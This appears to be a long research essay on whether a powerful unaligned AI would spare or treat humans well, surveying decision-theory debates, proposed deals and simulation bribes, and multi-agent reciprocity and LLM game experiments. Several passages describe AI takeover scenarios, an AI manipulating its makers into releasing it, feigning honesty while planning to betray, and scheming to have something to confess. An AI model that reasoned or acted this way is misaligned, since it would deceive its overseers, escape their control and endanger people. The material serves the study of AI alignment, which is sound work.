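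One critic made the same point as Christiano about happiness that arises by accident, and an example shows how much a deliberate effort could add. Suppose a computer running the best possible experiences produces 1,000 times as much value as one doing ordinary work. A civilization that devotes 1% of its computers to such experiences then produces 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1 = 10.99 times as much value as an equally large one that devotes none. The main question is therefore who is more likely to try to create good lives. Barnett answered that an AI could give itself intensely good experiences for selfish reasons, and that these would count just as much. The critic expected selfish agents to be inefficient at this because they have no reason to create more beings like themselves.

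Another critic offered a toy model in which there are a million possible moral values and humanity holds a thousand of them, including utilitarianism, with equal weight. An aligned AI gives utilitarianism a weight of 1/1,000. An unaligned AI holds *S* values drawn at random, so it has a probability of *S*/1,000,000 of including utilitarianism, which then gets a weight of 1/*S*. The expected weight of utilitarianism is one in a million, whatever *S* is. Anyone whose values are already in humanity's set should therefore prefer to keep that set rather than draw a new one at random.

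Barnett objected that the next human generation also draws its values anew, and that utilitarianism barely existed 500 years ago. He thinks the wish to create good experiences is simple enough that many kinds of mind could arrive at it, especially minds that learn from human writing. The critic agreed that AIs wouldn't draw their values entirely at random, but thought humans become utilitarians largely because they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, which an AI may lack. In gradient descent, for instance, the reward changes the system without being one of its inputs, so it is unclear whether the system could experience the reward as pleasure.

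Part of this dispute was about what kind of AI they had in mind. Barnett was imagining systems that companies had trained to be useful and agreeable, much like employees who don't share all of their employer's goals. The critic said he might agree in that case, but he would call it fairly successful alignment. In a related discussion, another commenter argued that if an AI seizes power, that is evidence that its makers failed to instill the values they wanted. This evidence would be missing if humans had chosen to hand over control.

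Even people who see considerable value in unaligned AI tend to put it far below Christiano's standard. In that related discussion, one participant valued unaligned AI at 15% of aligned AI, assuming either was built immediately. The other expected AIs that took over to achieve 10% to 30% of the value of human control, but estimated 50% to 90% for aliens. He rated aliens higher partly because he thought their position was somewhat like ours, so we should be fairly willing to trade places with them.

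## Whether a cooperative AI would treat powerless humans well

Nate Soares, who developed functional decision theory with Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued in 2022 that a superintelligent paperclip maximizer would not leave humanity a few stars. People sometimes hope it would, because agents that follow functional or updateless decision theory cooperate with their twins. Soares thinks the maximizer would deal fairly with other superintelligences and turn humans into paperclips, because each of these would get it more paperclips.

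If he is right, an AI that cooperates only for decision-theoretic reasons can easily fail the reversal condition. If it had been in our position of power, it would have let us inherit the world only if it expected to gain.

### What humans have to offer

Soares argues that such agents cooperate because the other party's choice depends on theirs. A functional decision theorist takes one box in Newcomb's problem only because the predictor's choice depends on hers, and she would take both if somebody had filled the boxes without predicting anything. She would also defect against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, just as PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. She might cooperate with the rock if she mostly expected to meet agents who punish defecting against rocks, but Soares doesn't think the universe is like that.

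The AI will treat humans well only if it expects more paperclips as a result. Humans can keep the AI locked up, but this gives it a reason to behave only if they would have kept a treacherous AI locked up. Suppose they can't tell what it will do, and guess that there is an even chance it will give them half the universe. They release it because a quarter of the universe on average seems better than waiting for the next AI. They would have released a treacherous AI for the same reason, and it would have kept the whole universe.

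We can put a number on how perceptive the humans must be. Suppose they release an honest AI with probability *r* and a treacherous one with probability *r* − *d*, and the honest AI gives them a share *h* of the universe. Honesty gets the AI more paperclips only if *r*(1 − *h*) > *r* − *d*, which simplifies to

*d* > *rh*.

If *r* is 0.6 and *h* is one half, the humans must be at least 30 percentage points less likely to release the AI if it is treacherous than if it is not.

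Soares doubts that they could manage this. An honest AI has an incentive to make its mind easy to read, but any AI has a stronger incentive to look honest while planning to cheat. An AI could also cooperate only with partners clever enough to find a password hidden in its code, which would let it stay on good terms with other superintelligences while betraying us. In practice, he expects that the AI will manipulate its makers into releasing it, or that a company will release it because a competitor is close behind.

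He adds that people who could read an AI this well wouldn't need its promise. They would also have to check that they wanted what it planned to build with their half, which is a large part of the alignment problem. With that much skill, they could keep the maximizer switched off until it designed an aligned AI that spent 0.1% of the universe on paperclips. Soares admits that this step isn't certain, and recognizing a trustworthy mind might be easier than building one.

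His argument implies that an AI could have exactly the disposition Christiano wants and still give us nothing. Selective reversal allows an AI to refuse anyone who would cede control to just any agent. Humans who release an AI they can't read are behaving like CooperateBot, whatever they intended, so the AI could refuse them.

One of Soares's readers suggested that an updateless AI, which judges its policies as if it didn't yet know which agent it would turn out to be, might be generous to humans because it could have been one. The reader called this the most plausible way for updateless reasoning to help us, but still unlikely. Another reader objected that an AI would probably adopt this kind of reasoning only after it knew what it wanted, and would then have no incentive to ignore its own goals.

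### Survival, a star and half the universe

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, accepted Soares's argument about half the universe. His complaint was that Soares kept returning to that figure, while the hope worth discussing was that an AI would spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on what living humans want. People in this debate often move between three outcomes that cost the AI very different amounts:

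| Outcome | What humans get | Rough cost to the AI, as a share of all it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | They stay alive on Earth | Under a billionth |
| A small share | A star system to use as they like | 10⁻²⁴ |
| A large share | Half the universe | One half |

Soares gives the figure for a star, and Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives the one for survival. An AI that expanded its industry as fast as possible might boil the oceans, and avoiding this would probably delay it by less than a month. The delay matters because about three distant galaxies a year move permanently out of reach, by the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation.

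By these figures, the AI would give up far more by leaving people alive where they are than by giving them a star later. The least demanding form of mercy might therefore be to scan everyone's brain, use the Earth as a factory, and run the copies somewhere else. Redwood Research estimates that this might take only a trillionth of the AI's resources, but counts it as death for anyone who would reject being scanned and copied on reflection.

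*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a future in which humanity survives, and perhaps flourishes, with a small share of resources. Someone who mostly wants their friends and children to live might be fairly satisfied with that outcome. But it does almost nothing to make the AI a good successor, because that depends on what happens to all the other galaxies.

The size of the share also changes what the AI needs to believe about humans. If *h* is a billionth, *d* can be smaller than a billionth, so humans would need hardly any ability to detect treachery. Soares replies that the AI could become confident that they had even less. Once it has taken over, it can study people's brains and records and see that they never looked in the right place. If the share were one star, the AI would need to get the probability below 10⁻²⁴, which is about the chance of calling 80 coin tosses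 in a row. He thinks a superintelligence could do this. In his view, it doesn't matter that humans are somewhat better than chance at telling good AIs from bad ones, because the AI only cares whether their decision about *this* AI depended on what it was going to do.

### An AI that cares slightly

The AI might also spare us for reasons unrelated to what we can offer. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend much more on preserving the environment or respecting gods they doubt exist. Training produces messy preferences, and he doesn't see how anyone can be confident that none of them will concern the civilization that built the AI.

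Soares answers that an AI with slight concern for us may not care about us as we are. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the suffering from it, and an AI with some fondness for humans might replace them with something it liked better. A reader of the Redwood notes made a similar point and put the chance that training would leave a useful kind of concern at about 1%. He argued that alignment would have to go quite well for concern to survive a superintelligence's efforts to satisfy it, and in that case the AI probably wouldn't have taken over.

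Redwood Research is much more optimistic. It gives an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either from its own preferences or because others would reward it, and about a 70% chance that the motive would exist and be strong enough. The motive might not be enough if the AI is impatient, or if several AIs are racing each other and none can risk losing a month. An AI might also kill people in order to win, which a tiny preference for their survival wouldn't prevent. Overall, Redwood estimates that about half of all people would die after a takeover, with a 25% chance of extinction. John Clark Levin instead expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, because he thinks humans would fight back rather than die passively as industry expanded.

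These estimates are guesses, according to the notes, but rounding can't explain a gap as large as the one between 1% and 85%. Only part of the gap exists because the 85% figure covers a wider range of motives. The rest comes from a disagreement about what motives an AI would have after a failed attempt at alignment.

### Payment from worlds that succeeded

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) proposes a way to give even an indifferent AI a motive to spare humans. If humans solve alignment and settle much of the universe, they should simulate many civilizations that are about to build advanced AI. When an unaligned AI takes over one of these civilizations, the simulators watch whether it binds itself never to harm the humans on its Earth. If it does, they give it ten planets in the real universe. Otherwise, it gets at most a computer to run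 on. Unlike the simulators in Christiano's exchange, they don't require the AI to be nice, and they don't give it their world.

An AI that has just taken over the real Earth can't be sure that it isn't in one of these simulations. If the probability that it is simulated is *q*, sparing the Earth gains it ten planets with probability *q* and loses it one planet otherwise. A paperclip maximizer should spare us if 10*q* > 1 − *q*, which is true when *q* is above 1/11.

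Delay adds to what the AI gives up. Matolcsi estimates that by waiting a year it would lose at most one part in 100 million of what it could reach. If one civilization in ten solves alignment and each of these runs one simulation, *q* is one tenth, and the reward must be more than nine times the loss, or about nine parts in 100 million of a universe. Matolcsi thinks people who don't want their families to die would readily promise ten parts in 100 million, which is slightly more.

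Soares argued that an AI would recognize the real world, partly because no simulation could match its computing power. The AI could test this by asking for the factors of an enormous number. Matolcsi replies that the simulators would control galaxies, and that under the rules an AI forfeits its reward if it runs such tests before binding itself. The simulators would still have to create worlds full of people who might suffer, unless they used actors or mindless imitations.

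A harder problem is who would compensate the AI for sparing us. Soares thinks our success or failure may already be nearly settled, even though we can't tell which it will be. If so, almost every version of our history that includes the same people ends the same way. If most of them fail, the few that survive would have too few resources to trade for even one star for all the others. Matolcsi answers that any sufficiently similar civilization could make the trade instead. But a more distant civilization has many more doomed worlds to care about, and less reason to choose ours.

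One commenter noted that there would be competing offers, since an AI that had won could run its own simulations and reward young AIs for taking everything. He compared this to two people fighting over a pie. If Alice would almost certainly win, Bob can expect to negotiate only a sliver. Greenblatt replied that about a hundred-millionth of the pie would be enough to keep people from being killed.

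Soares had claimed that simulators couldn't direct their payments to civilizations that really existed, but he later conceded, after a private discussion with Matolcsi, that this was wrong. For example, aliens could wait until a species in their own region was about to launch an unaligned AI. But he pointed out that they then wouldn't need to secretly promise the AI two stars if it gave its makers one. They could openly buy the makers from the AI for one star and give the makers another.

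He considers a sale of this kind more likely than a rescue by distant worlds. The AI might store scans of human brains in case it met someone who wanted them. Some buyers might be honoring an agreement to rescue civilizations like their own, and Soares granted that the share of such buyers isn't vanishingly small. Others might simply be kind, or might have plans for us that we would hate. The reader of the Redwood notes gave present or future trade with aliens a 5–10% chance of making the AI spare us. He thought it would require aliens who would miss humans in particular, even if a trillion happy beings lived somewhere else.

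An AI that spares us for payment hasn't shown that it would have treated us well if it had been in our place, because the generosity comes from whoever pays. One commenter observed that if the payers are humans who solved alignment, the total amount of human success doesn't grow, because some worlds are giving up planets to save people in others. The scheme may save lives, but failing at alignment would still be nearly as great a loss for the universe.

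### Deals while humans still have power

Before an AI can take over, humans control money, computers and what happens to the AI next, so they could offer these directly to an unaligned AI in exchange for a confession or help making its successors safe. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* considers confessions the most promising trade when they come with evidence that humans can check immediately. Humans would find it much harder to check a promise never to rebel.

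An early AI may have good reason to accept a deal with humans. Suppose it has a 1% chance of taking over and values every galaxy equally. Humans offer it a share *s* of the future if it gives up that chance, and it thinks they will keep their word with probability *g*. It should accept if *gs* > 0.01, so if *g* is 50%, any share above 2% is enough. But if its chance of taking over were 60%, it should refuse even the whole universe, because it would have only a 50% chance of receiving it.

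Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) suggests training AIs to prefer a certain $40 to a 50% chance of $100, even though the gamble is worth $50 on average. An AI with this preference would also tend to take a modest payment over a small chance of ruling the world. For this to work, developers would have to instill the preference in an AI whose other goals they had failed to control.

Trust is a problem on both sides. In many of these deals the AI, like the farmer in Hume's story, has to help first. After it confesses, its developers might retrain it and give it nothing in return. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* says AIs are badly placed to judge such promises because humans control so much of what AIs see. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* adds that researchers regularly deceive models in safety tests, so a genuine offer may look like another test. It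 describes a proposal for companies to mark honest statements with a special tag and compensate models they have deceived. A company also has no authority to promise a share of humanity's future. And a badly designed reward could encourage an AI to scheme so that it has something to confess.

Transformer reports that Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's model welfare work, tried a small deal with the company's older model Claude 3 Opus. They let it object to tasks it didn't want to do, hoping it would then not lie to them. In one version, they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid. But offering money changed its behavior no more than letting it take its objection to Fish. The result shows that a model can respond to an offer, but it is weak evidence that payment would sway a model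 with ambitions of its own.

Accepting a deal is also weak evidence that an AI meets the reversal condition. An AI that would have shut us out may still confess to us in exchange for a good enough offer, and it may stop trading once it can take whatever it wants. Counterfactual reciprocity is supposed to protect us in that later period, when we can no longer enforce anything.

Thompson (2025) argues in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* that ordinary incentives could last longer than this. He models an AI that gives human welfare no weight and wants zinc that humans own. If humans can punish theft, the AI buys the zinc. If it is too strong to punish but has rivals, it limits what it takes so that people don't flee to a rival. An AI with no rivals still leaves people enough to stay productive, as a sensible autocrat would. Even an AI with no lasting stake in humanity may pay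 in advance, because it can't steal goods that people haven't made yet. Humans do worse in each successive case, but the worst outcome occurs only if they can neither punish nor escape the AI and it is also shortsighted.

The later cases depend on humans producing something the AI can't get more easily without them. A medieval lord needed his peasants because nobody else would farm the land. A superintelligence could build machines to mine its zinc, and the people living above the ore would be in the way. Thompson's model explains why a strong AI might exploit useful humans instead of destroying them, but Soares worries about humans who are no longer useful.

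### The premise in dispute

Soares and his critics mostly agree that decision theory doesn't make an AI kind, and Greenblatt accepts that it won't get us half the universe. They disagree about the premise that nothing else would give the AI enough reason to spare us. That premise holds only if training leaves the AI without even a slight preference for sparing us and nobody would offer it anything in exchange for doing so. Because keeping us alive would take so few of the AI's resources, even a weak motive of either kind might be enough. Whether one exists depends on what training does to an AI's preferences and on who else is in the universe, which are questions outside decision theory.

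An AI that gave up a billionth of its resources to keep us alive would have had to give up nearly all of them to let us inherit the world. A motive just strong enough to make it keep us alive would be far too weak to make it cede control.

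## Whether selection among interacting agents produces reciprocity

Evolving in groups left most humans willing to return favors and quick to resent cheats. AI systems that learn by dealing with one another might pick up similar habits without being designed to, and this could supply the motive that Soares doubts an AI would have. Learning agents do sometimes learn to reciprocate, but nearly all the evidence comes from agents that can help and hurt each other about equally. That would not be true of humans and an AI that had become more powerful than them.

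### When helping pays

In the earlier game, two players each keep $1 or give the other $3. In a repeated version, each round has a probability *w* of leading to another with the same partner, and both players give until the other keeps the dollar, then never give again.

A player who always gives gets $3 a round. One who keeps the dollar at once gets $4 in the first round and $1 in each later one. If *w* is one half, the match lasts two rounds on average, so giving earns $6 and keeping earns $5. If *w* is one quarter, giving earns $4 and keeping earns about $4.33. The two break even at one third. In general, if helping costs *k* and brings the partner *b*, it pays when

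*wb* > *k*.

This is the same rule as for superrational players, except that the chance of meeting again replaces the correlation. The players don't have to think alike, but each must be able to make the other regret a betrayal.

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives the same condition for reinforcement learners, which adjust their behavior by trial and error to earn more reward. Here *w* is the weight a learner puts on the next round's reward compared with this one's. Permanent retaliation is fragile because one mistaken move ends cooperation for good. The simulated learners settled more reliably on a forgiving strategy, which is to give if both players did the same thing last round and keep otherwise. This strategy requires *w* to be above *k*/(*b* − *k*), which is one half in this game.

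The political scientist Robert Axelrod made such strategies famous around 1980, when he invited researchers to submit programs for a tournament of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. The winner was tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. Axelrod published the results and held a second, larger tournament, and tit for tat won again. It never outscores its partner in a match, but it scores well with other cooperators and loses little to defectors. Axelrod also simulated evolution by letting programs multiply in proportion to their scores. One program that exploited easily exploited entries did well at first, then declined as those entries died out.

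Tit for tat is less stable among learners. Geng and colleagues point out that a partner who cares enough about the future will respond to tit for tat by cooperating unconditionally. When their agents learned to choose among whole strategies, the population moved from constant defection to tit for tat, then to a more generous version of it, and then cycled among several strategies, including unconditional cooperation. Cooperation stayed close to 100% throughout the cycle.

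### Reputation and partner choice

Agents who will never meet again can still have a reason to cooperate if others learn how they behaved. Suppose a future partner knows your reputation with probability *q*. Under the simplest norm, where helping earns a good reputation and refusing earns a bad one, Geng and colleagues find that the condition for cooperation becomes *wqb* > *k*. With *w* at 0.9 in the dollar game, partners must know your reputation at least 37% of the time.

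Under this norm, refusing to help even a known cheat gives a person a bad reputation. Under better norms, the judgment also depends on the recipient's reputation, much as selective reversal excuses an AI for refusing to help a civilization that would have refused everyone else.

Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, placed a single learner in a population that already followed norms of this better kind. In each encounter, a donor saw the recipient's reputation and decided how much to give, then the recipient sent a signal that affected the donor's reputation. Standard learners treated everybody alike, because an act's effect on later rewards passed through too many other agents for them to trace. Lin and colleagues built a learner that modeled those agents and calculated how its acts would change their behavior toward it. It learned to discriminate, and reached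 99% of the full-cooperation benchmark. Its only goal was its own reward, so it had no reason to keep helping if nobody would hear about it.

Agents can also choose whom to deal with. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which learners could see how others had behaved and pick partners accordingly. They in effect discovered tit for tat, seeking out cooperators and avoiding or retaliating against defectors. Partner choice punishes defectors without anyone having to attack them, but it excludes honest agents with nothing to offer just as much, because nobody gains by choosing them.

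### Learners that become reciprocators

Selfish learners can fail to cooperate even when cooperation would benefit them. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, used a game in which helping reduced the helper's reward by 2 and raised the partner's by 4, so cooperation could benefit both if *w* was above one half. Purely selfish learners trained with *w* at 0.9 still ended in mutual defection. Reciprocating benefits a learner only if its partner also reciprocates, and two new learners that keep defecting never discover that benefit.

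Baker's remedy was to make agents share random amounts of their reward during training, while giving each only a noisy indication of how much. An agent that can't tell whether its partner is a friend has to watch what the partner does. When Baker then tested the agents without sharing, they cooperated with each other and defected more against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Reciprocity never appeared when agents trained as teammates who knew their shares were almost equal. In three-player games, agents also considered how a stranger had treated others, but they were far from perfect at tracking reputations over many rounds.

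Another approach, opponent shaping, trains an agent to influence how its opponent learns. Early versions, from 2018 onward, calculated how the agent's behavior would change the opponent's next learning step. This can produce cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but the agent has to assume that its opponent follows a particular learning rule, and that assumption is usually wrong if the opponent is also trying to shape the agent.

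*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports cooperation without this assumption. Its agents played matches of 100 rounds, half against another learner and half against fixed strategies chosen at random. Nobody told the agents whom they were facing, so they had to work it out during the match. The agents learned to cooperate with each other. When the researchers removed the fixed strategies or identified the opponent in advance, the agents learned to defect.

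The researchers then tested the steps of this process separately. An agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to adapt to its opponent within a match. They stopped this agent from learning between matches and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means rewarding the other side just enough to keep it cooperating while taking most of the gains. But when two extortionists trained against each other, each pushed the other toward cooperation.

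These agents became cooperative because each could put pressure on the other. The frozen agent, which could adapt during a match but couldn't change its overall strategy, was exploited. It is the closest thing in the experiment to a weaker party, and the agent that exploited it went through the same kind of training that produced cooperation between equals.

Morri and colleagues built an agent that uses something like role reversal. It predicts how its opponent will respond to an action, then uses its own reward estimates to judge how well the opponent would do, as if the two had traded places. When cooperating, it adds this figure to its own expected reward. This is the literal golden rule, because the agent takes the other's position but keeps its own preferences. The method can work with unequal payoffs, but both sides must have the same available actions and the same basic incentives,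 which would not be true of humans and a superintelligence.

Imagining the other side's position also helps the agent to punish. It learns a hostile policy by subtracting the figure, so that it looks for actions that leave the opponent worse off. By switching between this policy and the kind one at the right times, a single agent could get ordinary learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have defected.

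### Agents that can see how similar they are

Agents can also cooperate without repeated play or reputation. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023) studies agents that meet once and observe a single number indicating how differently they make the decision. This is much less information than the full source code that FairBot needs.

In the simplest version, each player submits a threshold and cooperates if the number is no higher than that threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. The payoffs are those of the dollar game. If both players submit a threshold of 1, they always cooperate and get $3 each. Suppose one of them tries to cheat a little by submitting 0.9. The gap is now 0.1, so the cheat cooperates 80% of the time and the other player 90% of the time. The cheat expects

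0.9 × $3 + 0.2 × $1 = $2.90,

which is less than before. Becoming less cooperative makes a player less similar to its partner, and the partner responds by cooperating less.

The work proves that, with a suitable measure of difference, this single number can support every outcome that full access to source code can. These are the outcomes that give each player at least as much as it could secure against a hostile opponent, and many are lopsided. A second theorem shows that the best equilibria give both players the same payoff if the game is symmetric, each player's action adds a separate amount to each payoff, and the measure meets some natural conditions. A player who was getting less could submit a copy of the other's policy. The theorem doesn't guarantee humans an equal payoff in a game with a superintelligence, because they can't copy its policy and the game would not be symmetric.

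The experiments used neural networks in a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation paid −1 and mutual defection −5. The networks took turns learning the best response to each other. An agent gains nothing by cooperating only with similar agents until another agent does the same, and networks that started from scratch generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of about −5.3 over 26 runs.

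The researchers then gave each network preliminary training to do well against both a copy of itself and a randomly generated opponent. It learned to cooperate with the copy and defect against the random opponent. After this, 26 of 28 pairs reached partial cooperation, and the average payoff rose to about −2.8. The networks had cooperated almost fully after the preliminary training but partly unlearned this when they trained against each other. The cooperation therefore came from the preliminary training, and interaction between the agents preserved some of it.

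Some current language models also respond to signals of similarity. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), six of nine models went from always defecting to always cooperating as their reported similarity to the other agent rose. But a disposition to cooperate with similar agents would mostly benefit other AIs.

### Learning in Newcomb-like problems

An AI might treat humans well because it reasons like an evidential or updateless decision theorist, so it matters whether training favors such reasoning. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied problems in which rewards depend on an agent's policy as well as on the action it takes. In their example, other drivers cut off a self-driving car known to be cautious, even when it drives aggressively.

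In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent takes only the opaque box with some probability, and the predictor fills that box with the same probability. The opaque box contains 10 when full, and taking both boxes always adds 5. An agent that always takes only the opaque box gets 10 each time, while one that always takes both gets 5.

Bell and colleagues consider value-based learners, which estimate how much reward each action brings and increasingly choose the best one. Suppose such a learner takes one box 80% of the time. One-boxing then earns it 8 on average and two-boxing earns it 13, so it starts taking both boxes more often. The predictor responds by filling the box less often, but two-boxing still looks better by 5. The learner ends up earning 5 a round, and its estimates never show that it could have earned 10 by always taking one box.

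They prove that if these learners settle on a policy and keep trying every action, the policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that each action it takes is the best one given that policy. When the opponent in a symmetric game follows the same policy as the agent, that policy is ratifiable only if two players using it would be in a Nash equilibrium. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, the only ratifiable policy is therefore to defect, even against a copy of oneself.

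This result doesn't cover every kind of training. Bell and colleagues note that learners that assign values to whole policies tend to find the one with the highest evidential expected utility. They leave policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, for later work. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites their result as a reason to build agents that evaluate policies more directly. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues describe idealized agents that predict their own actions along with everything else in the world. Such an agent treats its choice as evidence about similar agents, so it cooperates with a twin. Agents can be similar because they share an origin, such as the same base model, or because they separately found the same solution to a problem.

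Even if training can produce agents with a non-causal decision theory, competition may not favor them. People often assume it would, because one-boxers leave Newcomb's problem richer, but *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that a causal decision theorist can commit in advance to one-boxing, or to any other policy that will make others treat her better.

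The two kinds of agent behave differently when it is too late to commit. Suppose a stranger tosses a coin and gives you $10,000 on heads if he predicted that you would pay him $100 on tails. Anyone who can commit before the toss should do so, since the bargain is worth $4,950 on average. Someone who first hears of it after the coin has landed tails can only lose $100, but an updateless agent pays anyway. The author argues that selection favors agents who, when observed, lead others to treat them well, and works against agents who also make sacrifices that nobody could have responded to.

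One commenter objected that a causal theorist who makes all the useful commitments has in effect adopted the other theory. The author conceded that adopting it might be the simplest way to generalize from such commitments, but thought competition would still select against it wherever it put an agent at a disadvantage. An AI that has already come to power is like someone who first hears about the coin after it has landed tails. The reversal condition tests whether such an AI would cede control anyway, and its success against rivals gives little reason to think it would.

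### Why the weak fall outside the bargain

The rule *wb* > *k* assumes that both sides can offer the same benefit. For a strong AI dealing with humans, *b* is what humans can give back, and we can add *h*, the harm they can do if it refuses to help them. Helping then pays if

*w*(*b* + *h*) > *k*.

If the AI gives up 1 unit of value to help humans, and they can return 0.2 units (*b*) or do 0.1 units of harm (*h*), it loses by helping even if it is certain to meet them again. As *b* and *h* approach zero, the AI gains only from help that requires it to give up very little, such as letting people survive.

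An AI might feel that it owes humans something for helping it before it became strong. Forethought suggests that an AI which had absorbed a sense of justice could be better disposed toward people who had taken its welfare seriously than toward people who had been indifferent. But repeated play rewards returning help only while the helper has more to offer. Baker notes that a learner facing tit for tat in a game of fixed length will cooperate until the last round and then defect. An AI that no longer needed humans would have the same incentive to defect by taking control.

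A more hopeful argument is that dispositions can outlive the conditions that produced them. People tip waiters in towns they will never revisit, perhaps because humans evolved in small groups where strangers were rare. An AI could likewise acquire a general habit of fairness and keep it after the habit stopped being useful.

The experiments make this less likely for an AI trained against many kinds of partner. The agents of Weis and colleagues learned to cooperate only when they had to work out whom they were facing. Some of their fixed opponents would have cooperated almost regardless of what the agents did, and exploiting such an opponent is the most profitable response. So the variety of opponents that led equals to cooperate also rewarded agents for noticing who wouldn't retaliate. An agent that never learned to make that distinction is more likely to keep a habit of fairness, but others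 could easily exploit it, and competition would tend to remove it.

### Training that might protect the weak

Developers could include partners who can never repay, but they would also have to change the rewards. An AI still rewarded only for its own gains would probably learn to ignore these partners, or to exploit them if they had anything worth taking.

One option is for strong agents to punish anyone who mistreats a weak one. A norm can do this by giving a bad reputation to anyone who refuses to help a recipient in good standing. The benefit *b* then comes from the onlookers, so the recipient doesn't have to provide it. This would work as long as the AI cared what the onlookers thought, but an AI with no rivals might have no onlookers.

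Another option is to let power shift between the agents. Suppose a coin toss before each round decides which of two players can give the other $3 at a cost of $1. Helping pays if the chance of another round is above one half, since the player who is helpless now may soon be able to give. Agents would learn to be generous from experience of both positions, which is close to what the reversal condition describes. But they would be generous because the positions might change again, and an AI that had permanently overtaken humans would know that its position was secure.

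Developers could also reward an agent directly for its weak partners' gains, by extending Baker's random sharing to partners who can't reciprocate. Baker's Prisoner's Dilemma players had equal power, so those results don't show whether kindness toward the helpless would last after the sharing stopped. If it did, it would be concern for others rather than reciprocity, and developers would have shaped part of what the AI wants. That may be easier than full alignment. Forethought thinks some desire for humans to do well by their own lights could be fairly common under some training schemes, whereas nobody would get the whole of human values without aiming for them. Forethought treats instilling this desire as a separate goal from making an AI deal well with actors of comparable power.

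Training might also make an AI actively hostile. Forethought finds it plausible that AI systems trained only on zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, are more likely to develop spite. In such a game, an agent that wants to win and an agent that wants its opponent to lose would make the same moves, so the rewards can't favor one motive over the other. The two motives lead to different moves in games where both sides can gain, because a spiteful agent will give up some of its own reward to hurt its partner. Forethought proposes comparing models trained only on zero-sum games with models that have also played cooperative or mixed ones. Baker's method could test this too, since the shares of reward can be negative, but Baker tried only positive ones.

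Spite would matter most to those who can't defend themselves. An indifferent AI might leave humans alone if it gained nothing by harming them, but a spiteful one would harm them even if it lost something by doing so. Avoiding purely competitive training could therefore protect humans in a way that teaching an AI to reciprocate with its equals would not.

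## What language-model training has produced so far

The simulated learners knew nothing about people when their training began. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, first learns to predict human writing, and its developers then train it to be a useful assistant. It may cooperate in a game because it has a lasting tendency to cooperate, because it is repeating what people have written about such games, or because it is reacting to the wording of the prompt. Only a lasting tendency would be much evidence of how it would treat people who depended on it.

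### Repeated games

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4 and four other models play ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas. In each round, each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the other player got 0.

GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds with a program that always cooperated. Another program defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round, then defected in the other nine, and finished with 90 points to the program's 10. If it had kept cooperating, it would have finished with 72 points and the program with 82.

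The researchers renamed the options, replaced points with dollars or coins, and invented new cover stories, and GPT-4 was still unforgiving in almost every version. But information about the other player could change its behavior. When they told GPT-4 that other players sometimes make mistakes, it started cooperating again. When they told it in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round.

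GPT-4 doesn't seem to have been planning ahead either. A selfish player who knows the game lasts ten rounds should defect at least in the last one, but GPT-4 didn't change its play at the end.

Other models have behaved differently. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), an early comparison with published results on human players, found that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do, and took this as a sign of good values. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, both models were especially forgiving in 100-round matches when the opponent defected only occasionally. Llama 3 exploited its opponents unless they always cooperated. Llama 2 and Llama 3 come from the same company, so one model's cooperation is poor evidence that its successor will cooperate.

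Some of this behavior is probably imitation. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) entered language models in a tournament like Axelrod's against 240 established strategies, and the models did at least as well as the best of these, such as tit for tat. But people have been writing about tit for tat for more than forty years, and a model trained on that writing doesn't need to discover the strategy. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) found that models could reproduce the average choices of human players without being told to act as particular kinds of people, as we would expect from systems trained on human writing. Such imitation is only partly reassuring, because a model that learned from us how to treat equals may also have learned how we treat much weaker creatures, such as ants.

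### Donor games over generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested whether groups of models could develop habits of generosity. They gave 12 copies of the same model 10 units of a resource each. In every round, half of the copies could give some of their units to a partner, who received twice that amount. No two copies met twice, but a donor could see what its partner had last given and how the recipient of that gift had behaved beforehand. After 12 rounds, the more successful half went on to the next generation, joined by six new copies that read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

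Over ten generations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more generous in three of its five runs. The first generation gave away between 50% and 54% of its resources on average in those three runs, and 44% and 47% in the other two. GPT-4o became less generous in all five runs. One first-generation GPT-4o agent planned to start by giving 20%, and one in the tenth generation planned to start with 6%.

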